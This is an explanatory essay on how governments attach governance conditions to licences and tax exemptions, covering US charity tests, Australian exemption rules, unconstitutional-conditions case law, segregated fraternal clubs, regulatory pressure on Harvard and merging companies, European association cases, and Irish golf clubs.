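# Using licences and tax exemptions to change the internal rules of private organisations

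## What it means to attach a governance condition to a licence or tax exemption

A governance condition is a requirement about how an organisation runs itself, which the organisation must meet to get or keep a privilege. A *privilege* is something valuable that a government may grant or withhold, such as a licence, permit, registration or tax exemption. The condition covers the organisation's internal governance rules, which set who may join, who decides, who oversees whom, and what procedures bind them. Governments have attached such conditions to the privileges of clubs, trade unions, charities, hospitals, banks and casinos. Proposals to license artificial intelligence would extend such conditions to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of these proposals involve a compute licence (permission to buy, own or use AI chips or data centres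 above a set scale), and others involve a deployment licence (permission to release a model or put it to use).

A government offers a privilege and states a condition, the organisation responds, and someone checks the response. The government then keeps, cuts or restores the privilege.

Most of the difficulty lies in how the organisation responds and how its compliance is checked. The response may be substantive compliance, where the organisation changes what it does as intended, or cosmetic compliance, where it adopts the required rule but carries on as before. Sociologists call this gap between formal policy and daily practice *decoupling*, and they also use the word for a gap between practice and the result it should have produced. The organisation may instead choose exit, which means giving up the privilege, changing its legal form, moving, or leaving the activity. An official or an outside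 reviewer (a person or firm independent of the organisation) may check compliance. Where the government has imposed a restriction, as when a bank regulator caps a bank's growth until its governance improves, it needs a release test, which is a stated standard that the organisation must meet before the restriction ends.

### The American organizational test

Charity law is a good example because the rules are public and tax authorities have had decades to find out where they go wrong. In the United States, section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts religious, charitable, scientific and educational organisations. To qualify, an organisation must satisfy the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, that it meets two tests. Under the Treasury regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), the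 *organizational test* covers the founding document and the *operational test* covers conduct.

An organisation passes the organizational test only if its articles (the charter, trust deed or other instrument that created it) limit its purposes to exempt ones. The articles must not expressly empower it to carry on activities that do not further those purposes, except as an insubstantial part of what it does. Its assets must also stay dedicated to an exempt purpose if it dissolves, under either the articles or state law. Articles that allow a charity to run a manufacturing business fail the test, however charitable the purpose they declare. Under the separate ban on private benefit, the organisation must show that neither its structure nor its operation serves its founder, the founder's family, its shareholders or other private interests, and the wording of its articles is not enough to show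 this.

The regulation states explicitly that good conduct does not make up for defective articles. The IRS's *Determination Letter 202009026* (2020) dealt with an organisation that passed the operational test but lost its exemption, back to the first day, because its documents lacked the purpose and dissolution clauses. In *Determination Letter 202319016* (2023), the defect was a clause leaving the organisation's remaining assets to its member clubs. The IRS agent explained what needed to change, but the organisation declined to change it and lost its exemption. It planned to reapply under another subsection of the code, a mild form of exit.

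The clause gives courts and state officials something to enforce when an organisation closes with money left over. However, a body that held its exemption before 27 July 1959 and never sought a new ruling does not have to amend its articles to meet the test.

The IRS has checked compliance weakly. Since July 2014, smaller organisations have been able to apply for exemption on a short form, the 1023-EZ. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, noted that applicants on this form attest that they meet the requirements instead of demonstrating it, and do not submit their organizing documents. For a 2019 study, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, read the documents of 347 approved organisations in 20 states. Its *Research Study #4* reports that 159 of them, or 46%, failed the organizational test. Earlier rounds found failure rates of 37%,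 26% and 42%. One approved organisation's articles gave its whole purpose as "to provide financial assistance to family members with mental health illness".

The IRS rejected these findings as "statistically unrepresentative", according to a newsletter item by Bruce Hopkins, *IRS Data Book for 2019 Published* (2020). That objection is fair for the national rate, since the samples included only corporations in states that post articles online for free. But when the IRS's own staff asked a selection of short-form applicants for documents or basic information, almost 20% did not qualify as a matter of law, despite their attestations, the Taxpayer Advocate Service reported in 2015. The IRS has still not agreed to collect the documents from everyone, although an official could check this condition by reading a few pages. The processing manual that the IRS (2026) put into effect in February keeps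 the short form in use.

### Four things a condition can fix

The dissolution clause is a condition on the **text of a rule**. Such conditions are easy to meet. The IRS publishes sample documents that contain the required provisions, so a founder can copy them in an afternoon, and the organisation's daily operations need not change.

A condition can also specify a **structure or an office-holder**. The Law Council of Australia's *Tax Laws Amendment (2013 Measures No. 2) Act 2013* (2016) mentions an example from New South Wales liquor law. Residents of a retirement village may hold a gathering where alcohol is sold only if a member of the residents' committee, or someone the committee nominates, is there to supervise. The village's operator may not run the gathering.

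A condition can require an organisation to follow a procedure. In New Zealand, registered charities must review their governance procedures at least every three years, with the first review due by 5 October 2026. *Governance Reviews* explains that charities will report in their annual return whether they have done the review and on what date. A board could truthfully report a review that took only ten minutes of a meeting.

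Finally, a condition can require a **result**, or at least conduct closely tied to one. The American rule on private benefit works this way, and one of the regulation's own examples shows why a government might want such a condition. An art museum exhibits promising local artists, none of whom is related to its trustees. All the exhibited works are for sale at prices the artists set, and the museum passes 90% of each sale to the artist and keeps 10% for its costs. The museum fails the private benefit test because its sales benefit the artists. A tax authority that required only an independent board would have accepted it.

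Applying a result condition requires judgement. Anyone can check whether a clause is there, but a tax official and a museum's lawyer can argue at length about whether a private benefit is "more than incidental". On governance, the IRS has mostly relied on textual conditions. It requires the clauses but only encourages charities to consider good governance practices.

### Australia's rule: follow your own rules

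Under Australia's Income Tax Assessment Act, as published on AustLII, a charity keeps its tax exemption only if it complies "with all the substantive requirements in its governing rules" and applies its income and assets solely for the purpose for which it exists. The same two conditions have applied to trade unions, hospitals, sports clubs and many other bodies since 1 July 2013. The government leaves most of the rules to the organisation but makes following them a condition of the exemption.

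The official reasoning, which the Law Council quotes in a submission calling for repeal, was that the tax office could already act against a body that pursued some other purpose, but that "inappropriate conduct" does not always amount to another purpose. For example, a charity can ignore its constitution while still doing broadly charitable work.

Whether an organisation meets the condition then depends on which of its rules are "substantive". Better Boards' *ATO Putting NFPs to the Test* (2015), drawing on the ruling by the Australian Taxation Office (ATO), lists rules that define rights and duties as substantive and rules about method as procedural. The requirement to keep a register of members and the criteria for admitting them are substantive, while the register's format and the admission process are procedural. Missing a quorum does not breach the condition. During consultation, the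 ATO rejected a proposal to count only rules about an organisation's purpose and status. The ATO's *Ruling Compendium* (2015) explains that the governing-rules condition would then duplicate the condition on income and assets, and that Parliament must have meant each to have a separate effect.

An organisation's own rules partly determine which breaches can threaten its exemption. General liquor laws are not part of a club's governing rules, so breaching them does not affect the exemption. But if the club's constitution says that the club must obey all liquor laws, the ATO treats that sentence as a substantive requirement. Holding organisations to their own rules therefore gives them a reason to promise less, and a careful lawyer would presumably advise the club to delete the sentence.

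The sanction is also a problem, because a body in breach loses its exemption for as long as the breach lasts, however small the breach, and the ATO says it has no power to excuse anyone. *Tax Exemption Ruling Finalised* (McGregor-Lowndes, 2015) contrasts this with the charity regulator's intermediate sanctions, which amount to putting an organisation on a good behaviour bond. The ATO's workaround was to say when it might decline to spend resources pursuing a breach that an organisation had reported and corrected. The Law Council objected on principle that an agency should not have to announce that it will leave a law unenforced. Its practical objection was that directors and auditors must still sign certificates of compliance, whatever the ATO chooses to investigate. The Law Council's illustrations are hypothetical, but the practical objection seems right to the extent that the people signing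 apply the law as written.

Requiring an organisation to follow its own rules also assumes that it has some. In 2025 an ATO assistant commissioner, Jennifer Moltisanti, told charity conferences that thousands of not-for-profits had failed to maintain their governing documents or their business registration details. Schulz (2025) reported that some said they had no governing documents or did not know where they were. Australia has since moved some way towards the American model. From 1 July 2026, according to the ATO's *Are your governing documents ready?* (2026), a non-charity that assesses its own exemption must have clauses in its governing documents that stop profits or assets going to particular people, both while it operates and when it winds up.

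### Three neighbouring devices

Governments can also impose a direct legal duty, which applies whether or not an organisation wants a licence or tax exemption. For example, Queensland law obliges the board of a grammar school to keep the school independent of any church, and the board cannot avoid this duty by giving up a tax exemption. But the Australian Taxation Office counts laws aimed at a particular type of body among that body's governing rules. The Law Council therefore argued that a school that unwittingly broke the church rule, say by teaching some subjects jointly with a religious organisation, might also lose its tax exemption, even if the school's regulator did not pursue the breach.

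A condition on a grant or purchase contract comes with government money, and the usual remedy for a breach is to stop or reclaim the payment. The ATO treated these conditions separately, on the basis that agreements creating obligations to third parties do not generally add to an organisation's governing rules.

Reduced penalties differ from conditions on a licence or tax exemption. Under the US federal sentencing guidelines, a court can lower the fine of a convicted company that had an effective compliance programme. This rewards an internal structure only after an offence, and a company may continue trading without such a programme.

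### Operating privileges and money-saving privileges

The pressure a governance condition puts on an organisation depends on what the organisation could still do without the licence or exemption. A casino cannot lawfully operate without a licence, whereas a sports club without a tax exemption can carry on and pay tax. Under the 2026 Australian rule, a body that lacks the required clauses and is not a charity becomes taxable and must lodge an income tax return, but the rule does not require it to close.

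A tax exemption may not be worth much effort to an organisation with little surplus to tax. Early figures from Australia are consistent with this. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had told 155,000 organisations to lodge an annual return confirming their entitlement to exemption. By July 2025, eight months after the original deadline, about 32,000 had done so, or one in five. But a Senate inquiry had heard complaints about poor communication and a complex process, and the ATO had suspended penalties for lateness, so the exemption's low value to some organisations is only one of several possible explanations.

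A tax exemption also leaves an organisation more room than a licence does to switch to a different set of conditions. In its plan for 2026–27, in the ATO's *ACNC Environment* (2026), the charity regulator expects more charity registrations because of the self-assessment reforms. Organisations that make this switch take on new conditions in place of the old ones, since registered charities generally have to meet separate governance standards. Under another section of AustLII's text of the *Income Tax Assessment Act 1997* (1997), a body that counts as a charity must register before it can have the exemption.

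The line between the two kinds of privilege is not sharp. A club that loses its liquor licence can still exist but cannot sell drink, and for some clubs that amounts to closing. American charitable status saves a charity tax and lets its donors deduct their gifts, so a charity that lives on donations may not survive losing it. McGregor-Lowndes worried that in Australia the loss of an exemption could close or shrink services, penalising people in need for the mistakes of a well-meaning board. The more an organisation depends on a privilege, the stronger the threat to remove it, and the more people other than its managers could be hurt if the government does remove it.

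## Legal limits on what a government may demand in return

Under the American doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, a government may not use a benefit to penalise someone for exercising a constitutional right, even if it never had to offer the benefit. For instance, a state does not have to give veterans a tax exemption, but if it does, it may not deny the exemption to veterans who criticise the governor.

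The unconstitutional conditions doctrine does not restrict most governance conditions, since nobody has a constitutional right to leave a dissolution clause out of a charity's articles or to run a bank without a risk committee. It matters when a condition affects what an organisation says, what it stands for or whom it admits, because American courts read the First Amendment as protecting association as well as speech. The main difficulty is distinguishing a penalty for exercising a right from a refusal to subsidise it.

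### Penalising speech and declining to pay for it

In November 1952 California adopted a constitutional amendment denying tax exemptions to anyone who advocated the violent overthrow of the government, or support for a foreign government in a war with the United States. From 1954 the form veterans used to claim their property-tax exemption included an oath that they advocated neither. Lawrence Speiser and another veteran of the Second World War crossed out the oath, and their assessors refused the exemption for that reason alone.

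In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the US Supreme Court reasoned that denying someone a tax exemption because of what they say deters speech just as a fine would. It therefore rejected the tax authorities' argument that an exemption is a "bounty", so withholding it cannot infringe anyone's speech.

Their decision was narrower than that reasoning. California's own courts had read the amendment as covering only advocacy that the state could punish as a crime, and the justices assumed, without deciding, that a state could deny exemptions to people who engaged in it. They objected to the burden of proof. The assessor could investigate and refuse even a veteran who had signed the oath, so the veteran had to persuade first the assessor and then a court that he was not an unlawful advocate. Someone whose speech was lawful but who could not prove it would lose the exemption, so the safe course was to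 say less. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Speiser v. Randall*, which records a 7–1 vote, summarises the case as a ban on making the exemption depend on the oath, which is a little broader than what the Court held. In ordinary tax matters the claimant must prove entitlement, as American charities do under the organizational test, but after *Speiser* a government that wants to withhold an exemption because of unlawful speech must prove that the claimant engaged in it.

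Twenty-five years later, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected an argument based on *Speiser* in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983). Taxation With Representation (TWR), a non-profit that campaigned on federal tax policy, wanted tax exemption under section 501(c)(3), a status that lets donors deduct their gifts. The IRS refused because lobbying would make up a substantial part of TWR's work. TWR argued that this limit on lobbying was an unconstitutional condition.

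Justice Rehnquist's opinion treats a tax exemption as much like a cash grant of the tax the organisation would otherwise have paid, and a donor's tax deduction as a grant of part of the gift. If a donor taxed at 30% gives $100, the deduction saves the donor $30, so in effect the Treasury contributes $30 and the donor $70. On this view, Congress had only declined to add the Treasury's share and had not punished TWR for lobbying.

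The two cases came out differently because of what each claimant stood to lose. Speiser lost a property tax exemption that had nothing to do with his opinions. TWR could still collect deductible gifts for everything except lobbying, and could lobby through a sister organisation exempt under section 501(c)(4), whose donors get no deduction. TWR's two predecessors had divided their work this way. The IRS apparently required only that the two bodies incorporate separately and keep records showing that deductible gifts did not pay for lobbying. The justices did not think this unduly burdensome. They also let Congress favour veterans' organisations by allowing them to lobby with deductible gifts, but said the case would be different if Congress had used its subsidies to suppress ideas it thought dangerous.

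The fullest statement of the test came in a case about grants. In 2003 Congress offered billions of dollars to organisations fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, on two conditions. Recipients could not spend the money on promoting prostitution, and they had to have a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. Several American organisations that did not promote prostitution objected to the second condition because they feared that denouncing prostitution would alienate some host governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes on preventing infection.

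In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the policy requirement by six votes to two, with Justice Kagan taking no part. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what a spending programme pays for from conditions that use the money to regulate speech outside the programme. The condition in *Regan* was permitted because TWR could lobby with other money. So was the one in *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), which barred family-planning clinics from advocating abortion in federally funded projects but let them do so in separate ones. A ban on editorials by public broadcasters was unconstitutional because it stopped a station from broadcasting any editorials, even if only 1% of its budget came from the federal government.

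The policy requirement failed because an organisation cannot hold a belief only while it spends federal money. The government proposed the *Regan* solution, in which either the organisation or an affiliate would take the pledge and the other could speak freely. Roberts answered that a clearly separate affiliate does not express the organisation's own views, and that the organisation could express them through a closely identified affiliate only by being obviously hypocritical.

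Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, saw the condition as simply a sensible way of choosing agents. Nobody would object, he wrote, if the government kept Hamas out of a programme for distributing American food aid, however efficient its welfare work. He also argued that money is fungible, so a grant for AIDS work frees an organisation's other funds for causes that undermine the programme. Above all, he argued, the organisations could refuse the grant and be no worse off than before Congress created it. He also read *Regan* differently, regarding its mention of a lobbying affiliate as inessential to the result.

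Scalia had a point that the test is vague. Roberts conceded that the line is "hardly clear", since a legislature can always try to describe its condition as part of the programme. But Scalia would instead ask whether the condition is relevant to the programme and whether anyone is truly coerced, and that test would let a government demand many professions of belief in return for funding. When the case returned in 2020, the justices voted five to three to uphold the same requirement for the organisations' foreign affiliates, because those affiliates have no First Amendment rights (SCOTUSblog, *United States Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, 2020).

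Almost every governance condition applies to the whole organisation. A requirement to have independent directors, for example, affects everything a charity does. That alone should not make the requirement unconstitutional, because appointing an independent director does not commit the charity to an opinion. A requirement to adopt an official position on a disputed public question is much more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. *Regan* is also a better defence for conditions on tax exemptions than for conditions on operating licences, because a state that refuses a casino licence is forbidding a business, and it would be odd to describe this as declining to subsidise one.

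### Must the state refuse a licence to a club that discriminates?

Opponents of segregated clubs argued that the Constitution sometimes requires a government to attach a condition to a licence or tax exemption. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to discriminate by race but does not apply to private clubs, so opponents had to show that the licence or exemption had made the club's discrimination the state's own act, which lawyers call *state action*.

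The Moose Lodge in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, refused to serve Irvis, a guest of a white member, in its dining room and bar because he was Black. Irvis asked the federal courts to make the state liquor board revoke the lodge's licence while it discriminated. In *Moose Lodge No. 107 v. Irvis* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the licence alone did not make the state responsible for the discrimination. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that private bodies receive electricity, water and police protection from the state, and that if any state benefit were enough, little would remain of the distinction between private and public conduct. The liquor board inspected the lodge's premises and required lists of its members, but had no part in its guest policy.

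Justice Douglas thought the scarcity of licences mattered. Harrisburg had 115 licences in effect against a quota of 45, so anyone opening a club that served Black members would have to buy a licence from an existing club. Club bars could also open for 140 hours a week, compared with 123 for hotels and restaurants. Rehnquist answered that the clubs had nothing like a monopoly, because hotels and restaurants sold liquor too. Douglas's argument is stronger where a privilege is rarer, because each licence given to one organisation then keeps another out.

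Irvis did win on one point. A Pennsylvania regulation required every licensed club to obey its own constitution and bylaws. The lodge and Irvis agreed that this was meant to catch bars posing as clubs. But after the lodge lost in the lower court, the national order changed its bylaws to extend the racial restriction to guests. The regulation would now have put the state's sanctions behind that restriction, so the justices ordered the board not to enforce it to that extent. A government that undertakes to enforce whatever rules an organisation has written takes on some responsibility for their content. Australia's condition that exempt bodies follow their own governing rules has the same form as the Pennsylvania regulation.

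Pennsylvania did not have to withhold the licence, but a state could choose to. A 1969 Maine law barred organisations with state licences from denying membership because of race, religion or national origin, but exempted religious and ethnic organisations. Maine's liquor commission then refused licences to 15 lodges of the Elks, another large fraternal order, whose constitution admitted only white citizens. The commission called this rule evidence of "bad moral character". Maine's highest court upheld the refusals on the basis of the state's public policy, without ruling on the lodges' morals.

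The lodges appealed, but in *B. P. O. E. Lodge 2043 of Brunswick v. Ingraham* (1973) the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal in one line, for want of a substantial federal question. Three dissenters wanted to hear the case, but Douglas's opinion for them concerned the exception for ethnic organisations, which he thought allowed other groups a kind of discrimination that Maine denied to whites. He did not question Maine's motive in opposing discrimination. The one-line dismissal gives later courts little reasoning to work with, but it meant that the lodges had to follow Maine's rule or give up their bars.

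### Tax exemptions and the whites-only clause

Five months before *Moose Lodge*, a federal court in Washington had reached a different result on tax in *McGlotten v. Connally* (1972). The plaintiff, McGlotten, said that an Elks lodge in Oregon had refused him membership solely because he was Black. He asked the court to stop the Treasury from granting tax benefits to any fraternal or non-profit organisation that excluded non-whites, but did not ask it to make the Elks admit him.

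The plaintiff won most of his case. *Taxes and Civil Rights* (Bittker and Kaufman, 1972) explains that the court treated fraternal orders' tax exemptions, and their donors' deductions for charitable gifts, as federal subsidies. The court held that subsidising a racially exclusive order violated both the Fifth Amendment and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in programmes that receive federal financial assistance. Non-profit social clubs kept their exemption because the court considered it more limited than fraternal orders' benefits.

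This was hard to reconcile with *Moose Lodge*, where the justices called the lodge "not publicly funded" although it no doubt had the same exemption. Bittker and Kaufman argued that the justices had not overruled *McGlotten*, since Irvis had complained only about the liquor licence. A federal court in Oregon took a similar view in *Falkenstein v. Department of Revenue, State of Oregon* (1972), rejecting the state's argument that its tax exemption for the Elks was no more state action than the Moose's liquor licence. The Supreme Court declined to suspend the Oregon ruling in December 1972 and dismissed an appeal against it the following month.

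The subsidy theory therefore supported two different arguments. In *McGlotten* it made the government answerable for what an exempt organisation did, and in *Regan* it allowed Congress to refuse the exemption. Bittker and Kaufman doubted that judges would take the theory very far, because if every tax concession counts as public spending, any citizen might claim a right to sue over a ruling that seemed too generous to someone else. They did not expect federal courts to welcome such claims.

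Congress settled part of the question in 1976 with section 501(i) of the tax code, which denies exemption to a social club if its charter, bylaws, other governing instrument or any written policy statement provides for discrimination on the basis of race, colour or religion. A 1980 amendment made an exception for some religious clubs. The provision covers the social clubs whose exemption *McGlotten* had left in place, but it applies only to written rules. A club with no such clause does not break it, even if its members never vote for a Black applicant. The Supreme Court went further for schools in 1983, when it upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt Bob Jones University.

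### What the Elks and the Moose did

The Moose and the Elks both dropped their whites-only clauses in 1973. The Moose did so in response to a lawsuit, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The Elks had begun to change earlier, when their 1971 convention gave the order's new head, E. G. Fournace, power to suspend the clause temporarily if a majority of the 2,166 lodges agreed. In an Associated Press story printed by The Decatur Daily Review, Fournace described the order as in the middle of a cautious about-face.

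It is hard to say how much the privileges contributed. The Elks were under heavy pressure over one clause, since within about two years they faced the loss of federal tax benefits, an Oregon tax exemption and 15 liquor licences in Maine. But the 1971 vote came before *McGlotten*, and American opinion on segregation was changing anyway. The timing suggests that the courts and licensing boards sped up a change that some members already wanted.

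The membership showed fewer signs of change. The Los Angeles Times reported that fourteen years after the repeal, the Moose lodge in Santa Ana, California, had 1,450 members, of whom 150 were Latino and none were Black. One lodge is too small a sample to represent an order of 1.8 million people, and the figures do not show how many Black applicants, if any, the lodge had turned away.

The evidence from the Elks is more direct, because their admission procedure kept out some applicants whom the clause would have barred. Any three members could reject an applicant. In Lompoc, California, a handful of members used this *blackball* against two Black applicants whom most voting members supported. One applicant's sponsor, Gary Stanley, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that members had definitely used the system to keep minorities out.

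In July 1989 the national convention adopted the Lompoc lodge's own proposal to replace the blackball with a two-thirds vote. By then California's attorney general was investigating possible civil rights violations, according to Deseret News' *Elks members vote yea on blacks but nay to women*. Lompoc admitted both men that September. On the same night, the Van Nuys lodge, also in California, rejected two other Black applicants under the new procedure, and it rejected them again later that month. An Elks official denied racism and told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that members "have a right to vote the way they feel". The lodge also turned down a white aide to the state senator who had nominated the two Black applicants, so members may have been voting partly against the senator. However, a critic of the lodge pointed out that it had no Black members.

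A regulator who checked the Elks' constitution after 1973 would have found nothing wrong with it. To find the problem at Lompoc, the regulator would have had to check who applied and who was admitted.

### Pressure without a published rule

The conditions described so far were written down, so an organisation could read them and challenge them in court. Officials can also press for changes through their discretion over investigations, approvals and audits, and the organisation may then never receive a formal condition to challenge.

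*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator. Her department was investigating insurance policies that the gun-rights organisation NRA endorsed for its members, some of which broke New York law. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated breaches if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risk of such business. Vullo argued that she had enforced insurance law and expressed the government's view, both of which officials may do.

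The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. A regulator may criticise an organisation and punish real offences, but may not threaten the companies it regulates to suppress the organisation's advocacy. The insurance offences were real, but they did not excuse the alleged threat. The NRA's victory had little practical effect. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo, the regulator, was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

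The federal government's demands on Harvard University went much further into internal governance. On 11 April 2025 three agencies wrote to Harvard that, to keep its federal funding, it must reduce the power of students and untenured staff, close its diversity programmes and change how it hired and admitted people. It must also pay for an outside reviewer to audit the range of viewpoints in every department, and report on its progress until at least the end of 2028. The officials argued that Harvard had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment, as civil rights law requires of bodies that take federal money, and that nobody is entitled to that money. Harvard refused, arguing that the government was trying to control what a private university taught and whom it employed. The government froze more than $2 billion in grants the same day.

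In September 2025 District Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard. She accepted that antisemitism on campus was a real problem, but found little connection between it and the research grants the government had cut. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had skipped the procedure the Civil Rights Act requires before a funding cut. The government appealed in December 2025, and the appeal was still pending at the start of 2026.

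President Trump also threatened to revoke Harvard's tax exemption, and in May 2025 announced that the government would do so. Since 1998, section 7217 of the tax code has made it a crime for the president, the vice-president, their staff and most cabinet members to ask the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit or investigation of a particular taxpayer. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. The White House said the IRS would act independently of the president, and by the end of 2025 the IRS had announced no revocation.

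The statute does not clearly cover a public statement that an IRS official might take as a hint, and it relies on the Justice Department, which answers to the president, to prosecute violations. Harvard could also contest a revocation in court, where *Speiser* and the government's own statements would help it. But donors might hesitate to give as soon as they heard the threat.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) got companies to change their diversity programmes without litigation. Transfers of broadcast and wireless licences, including those in mergers, need its approval, which depends on whether the transfer serves "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". In 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that companies seeking approval should end what he regarded as discriminatory diversity programmes. In May Verizon wrote to him promising to abolish its diversity roles and its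 targets for the make-up of its workforce, and the FCC approved its $20 billion purchase of Frontier the next day. T-Mobile made a similar promise in July, saying the change was in substance as well as name, and within days won approval to buy most of UScellular.

Later that month the film company Skydance won approval to take over Paramount, the owner of the CBS network. It had committed to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman for at least two years to hear complaints of bias at CBS.

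Carr argued that such programmes can themselves be unlawful discrimination, and that a company which discriminates is not serving the public interest. Anna Gomez, the commissioner who dissented from the Paramount approval, objected that the agency was using its power over mergers to control employment policy and news coverage, which it had no authority to regulate directly. Carr's argument would be stronger if the FCC had first found that any of these companies had broken the law. The ombudsman is the more serious constitutional problem because it concerns how a news organisation handles its own reporting.

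Nobody is well placed to challenge an unconstitutional condition in court when the organisation formally volunteered to accept it. A company whose merger has just been approved, for example, has little to gain from suing the agency that approved it. The condition can therefore survive as long as the organisation values the privilege more than the right it gave up.

### Freedom of association in Europe

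Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of association. The European Court of Human Rights tests conditions on benefits in the same way as other state measures. It asks whether the state has interfered with this freedom and, if so, whether the interference has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. The last step is a test of proportionality, so a mild condition may pass where a harsh one with the same purpose would fail.

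In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Grande Oriente d'Italia, an Italian masonic association that had challenged a regional law. The law required candidates for certain public posts to declare that they were not Freemasons. Italy argued that this did the association little harm. The judges thought that even a small loss of members could matter, and that it was unnecessary to bar people who had done nothing wrong just because they were members.

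A Dutch case had the opposite outcome. The Reformed Political Party, a small Calvinist party, did not let women stand as its candidates for religious reasons. A Dutch court ordered the state to stop the party's subsidy in 2005, and a higher administrative court restored it two years later. The Dutch Supreme Court then held that the state had to take some action against the rule. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights dismissed the party's complaint as plainly unfounded, giving great weight to equality between the sexes.

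The requirement of a basis in law would also apply to informal pressure of the kind Vullo allegedly used. A European government that used private hints to pressure an organisation into changing its rules would first have to point to a published law allowing this.

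## How a single organisation chooses between its rule and the privilege

The Elks faced several threats at once, so their case cannot show how much any one of them mattered. A simple model separates the parts of the decision. An organisation changes its rule when

*p* × *V* > *C*

Here *V* is what the privilege is worth over some period, such as a year, to the people who control the organisation, *p* is the chance that they will lose the privilege in that period if they keep the rule, and *C* is what changing the rule would cost them.

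Voting members control a members' club. Anyone the rule keeps out has no vote, so the model does not include what they would gain from admission. *C* is often something other than money, such as a more crowded golf course, the loss of company that members like, or a belief that the change is wrong. *V* counts only what the members cannot replace cheaply. *p* depends on the wording of the law, whether anyone complains and how the courts decide.

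### A worked example

A hypothetical men-only club has 500 voting members, and its bar licence is worth €200,000 a year to them. The members think they have a 30% chance of losing it if they keep excluding women, so their expected loss is €60,000, or €120 each. If the average member would pay €80 a year to keep the rule, changing it costs them €40,000 in total, which is less than the expected loss, so the club should admit women. The break-even chance of losing the licence is 20% (€40,000 divided by €200,000). If a lawyer persuades the members that the real chance is 15%, their expected loss falls to €30,000 and they keep the rule.

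The club could choose cosmetic compliance, which is cheaper, by admitting women on paper but reserving weekend mornings for existing members. Suppose this costs the members €10,000 and leaves a 5% chance of losing the licence, which adds an expected loss of €10,000. The club could also exit by giving up its licence and sending members to a commercial bar next door, at a cost of €35,000 a year in money and inconvenience.

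| Option | Yearly cost with weak checks | Yearly cost with strict checks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rule and risk the licence | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Admit women on equal terms | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Admit women on paper only | €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Give up the licence | €35,000 | €35,000 |

With weak checks, the club changes its rule only on paper. Strict checks raise the chance of losing the licence after a paper change from 5% to 25%, which makes that option as bad for the club as defiance. But the club still does not admit women on equal terms, because giving up the licence is now its least bad option. A regulator that improves inspection without making it worse for the club to give up the licence may lose its influence over the club. Some Norwegian companies, for example, avoided a quota for women on their boards by changing their legal form.

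The model uses an average, but the result of a vote depends on the members who complete the required majority. The model also covers only an organisation deciding alone. In the early 1970s, British trade unions changed what each stood to gain or lose from registering by refusing together.

### Irish golf clubs and the right to sell drink

Irish clubs that register with the courts may sell alcohol to members and certain visitors. They also pay no tax on the bar's profits, as Carol Coulter, then legal affairs editor of the Irish Times, pointed out in *Being female still handicap as judgment puts men first*.

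Section 8 of Ireland's *Equal Status Act, 2000* lets anyone ask the District Court to declare that a registered club discriminates by "rule, policy or practice". On the first finding, the court must suspend the club's registration for up to 30 days, and the suspension must not disadvantage the club's employees. After a second finding, section 10 bars the club from obtaining or renewing its registration while the finding stands. A club that has reformed can ask for a fresh decision to end the sanction.

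The Act did not forbid registered clubs to discriminate. Hugh Geoghegan, a Supreme Court judge, later called it "extraordinary" that a club willing to give up its drinks licence could discriminate for ever without penalty. His colleague Adrian Hardiman thought the drafters were telling men's clubs that the state could not stop them but would try to spoil their enjoyment, according to The Irish Times' *Golf club allowed to exclude women from membership*.

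Coulter wrote that after the Equality Authority, the state's anti-discrimination body, took Portmarnock Golf Club to court, all of some 400 golf clubs except Portmarnock and Royal Dublin changed their rules to admit women. Shay Keenan's survey of clubs after the Act, for *Still waiting for ladies' day to arrive*, supports her on the outcome. Every club that replied from Leinster, Munster and Connacht, which cover most of the Republic, had offered women full membership. Portmarnock and Royal Dublin are both in Leinster, so presumably neither replied.

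But Coulter's account gives the court case too much credit. Very few clubs had ever shut women out completely. Most had made them associates, who paid less, could play only at certain times and had no vote. Many had dropped this arrangement before the Act. The Irish Times surveyed 261 clubs in the Republic for *Women golfers reject equality*, apparently from the late 1990s. It found that 175 offered women full membership, 84 offered only associate membership, and the same two were men-only. The share offering full membership had risen from 52% to 66% in four years.

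If those clubs were typical, the Act can explain why no more than a third of the 400 clubs, or about 130, changed their rules. At the earlier pace, the clubs that had not yet changed would have needed roughly another ten years, so the threat to their licences probably sped up the change. Most clubs had also changed their rules before the Portmarnock case began in April 2003. Madeleine Lyons reported this in *A good walk being spoiled* in October 2002 and credited the Act. About 30 newer clubs had a different reason, since they had taken European Union building grants that required equal treatment.

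The clubs that were slowest to offer equal membership fit the model. Only 13 of the 49 clubs surveyed in Dublin offered it before the Act, compared with about three-quarters of those elsewhere. Dublin clubs were short of weekend tee times, so each new full member took more weekend playing time from existing members than at clubs elsewhere.

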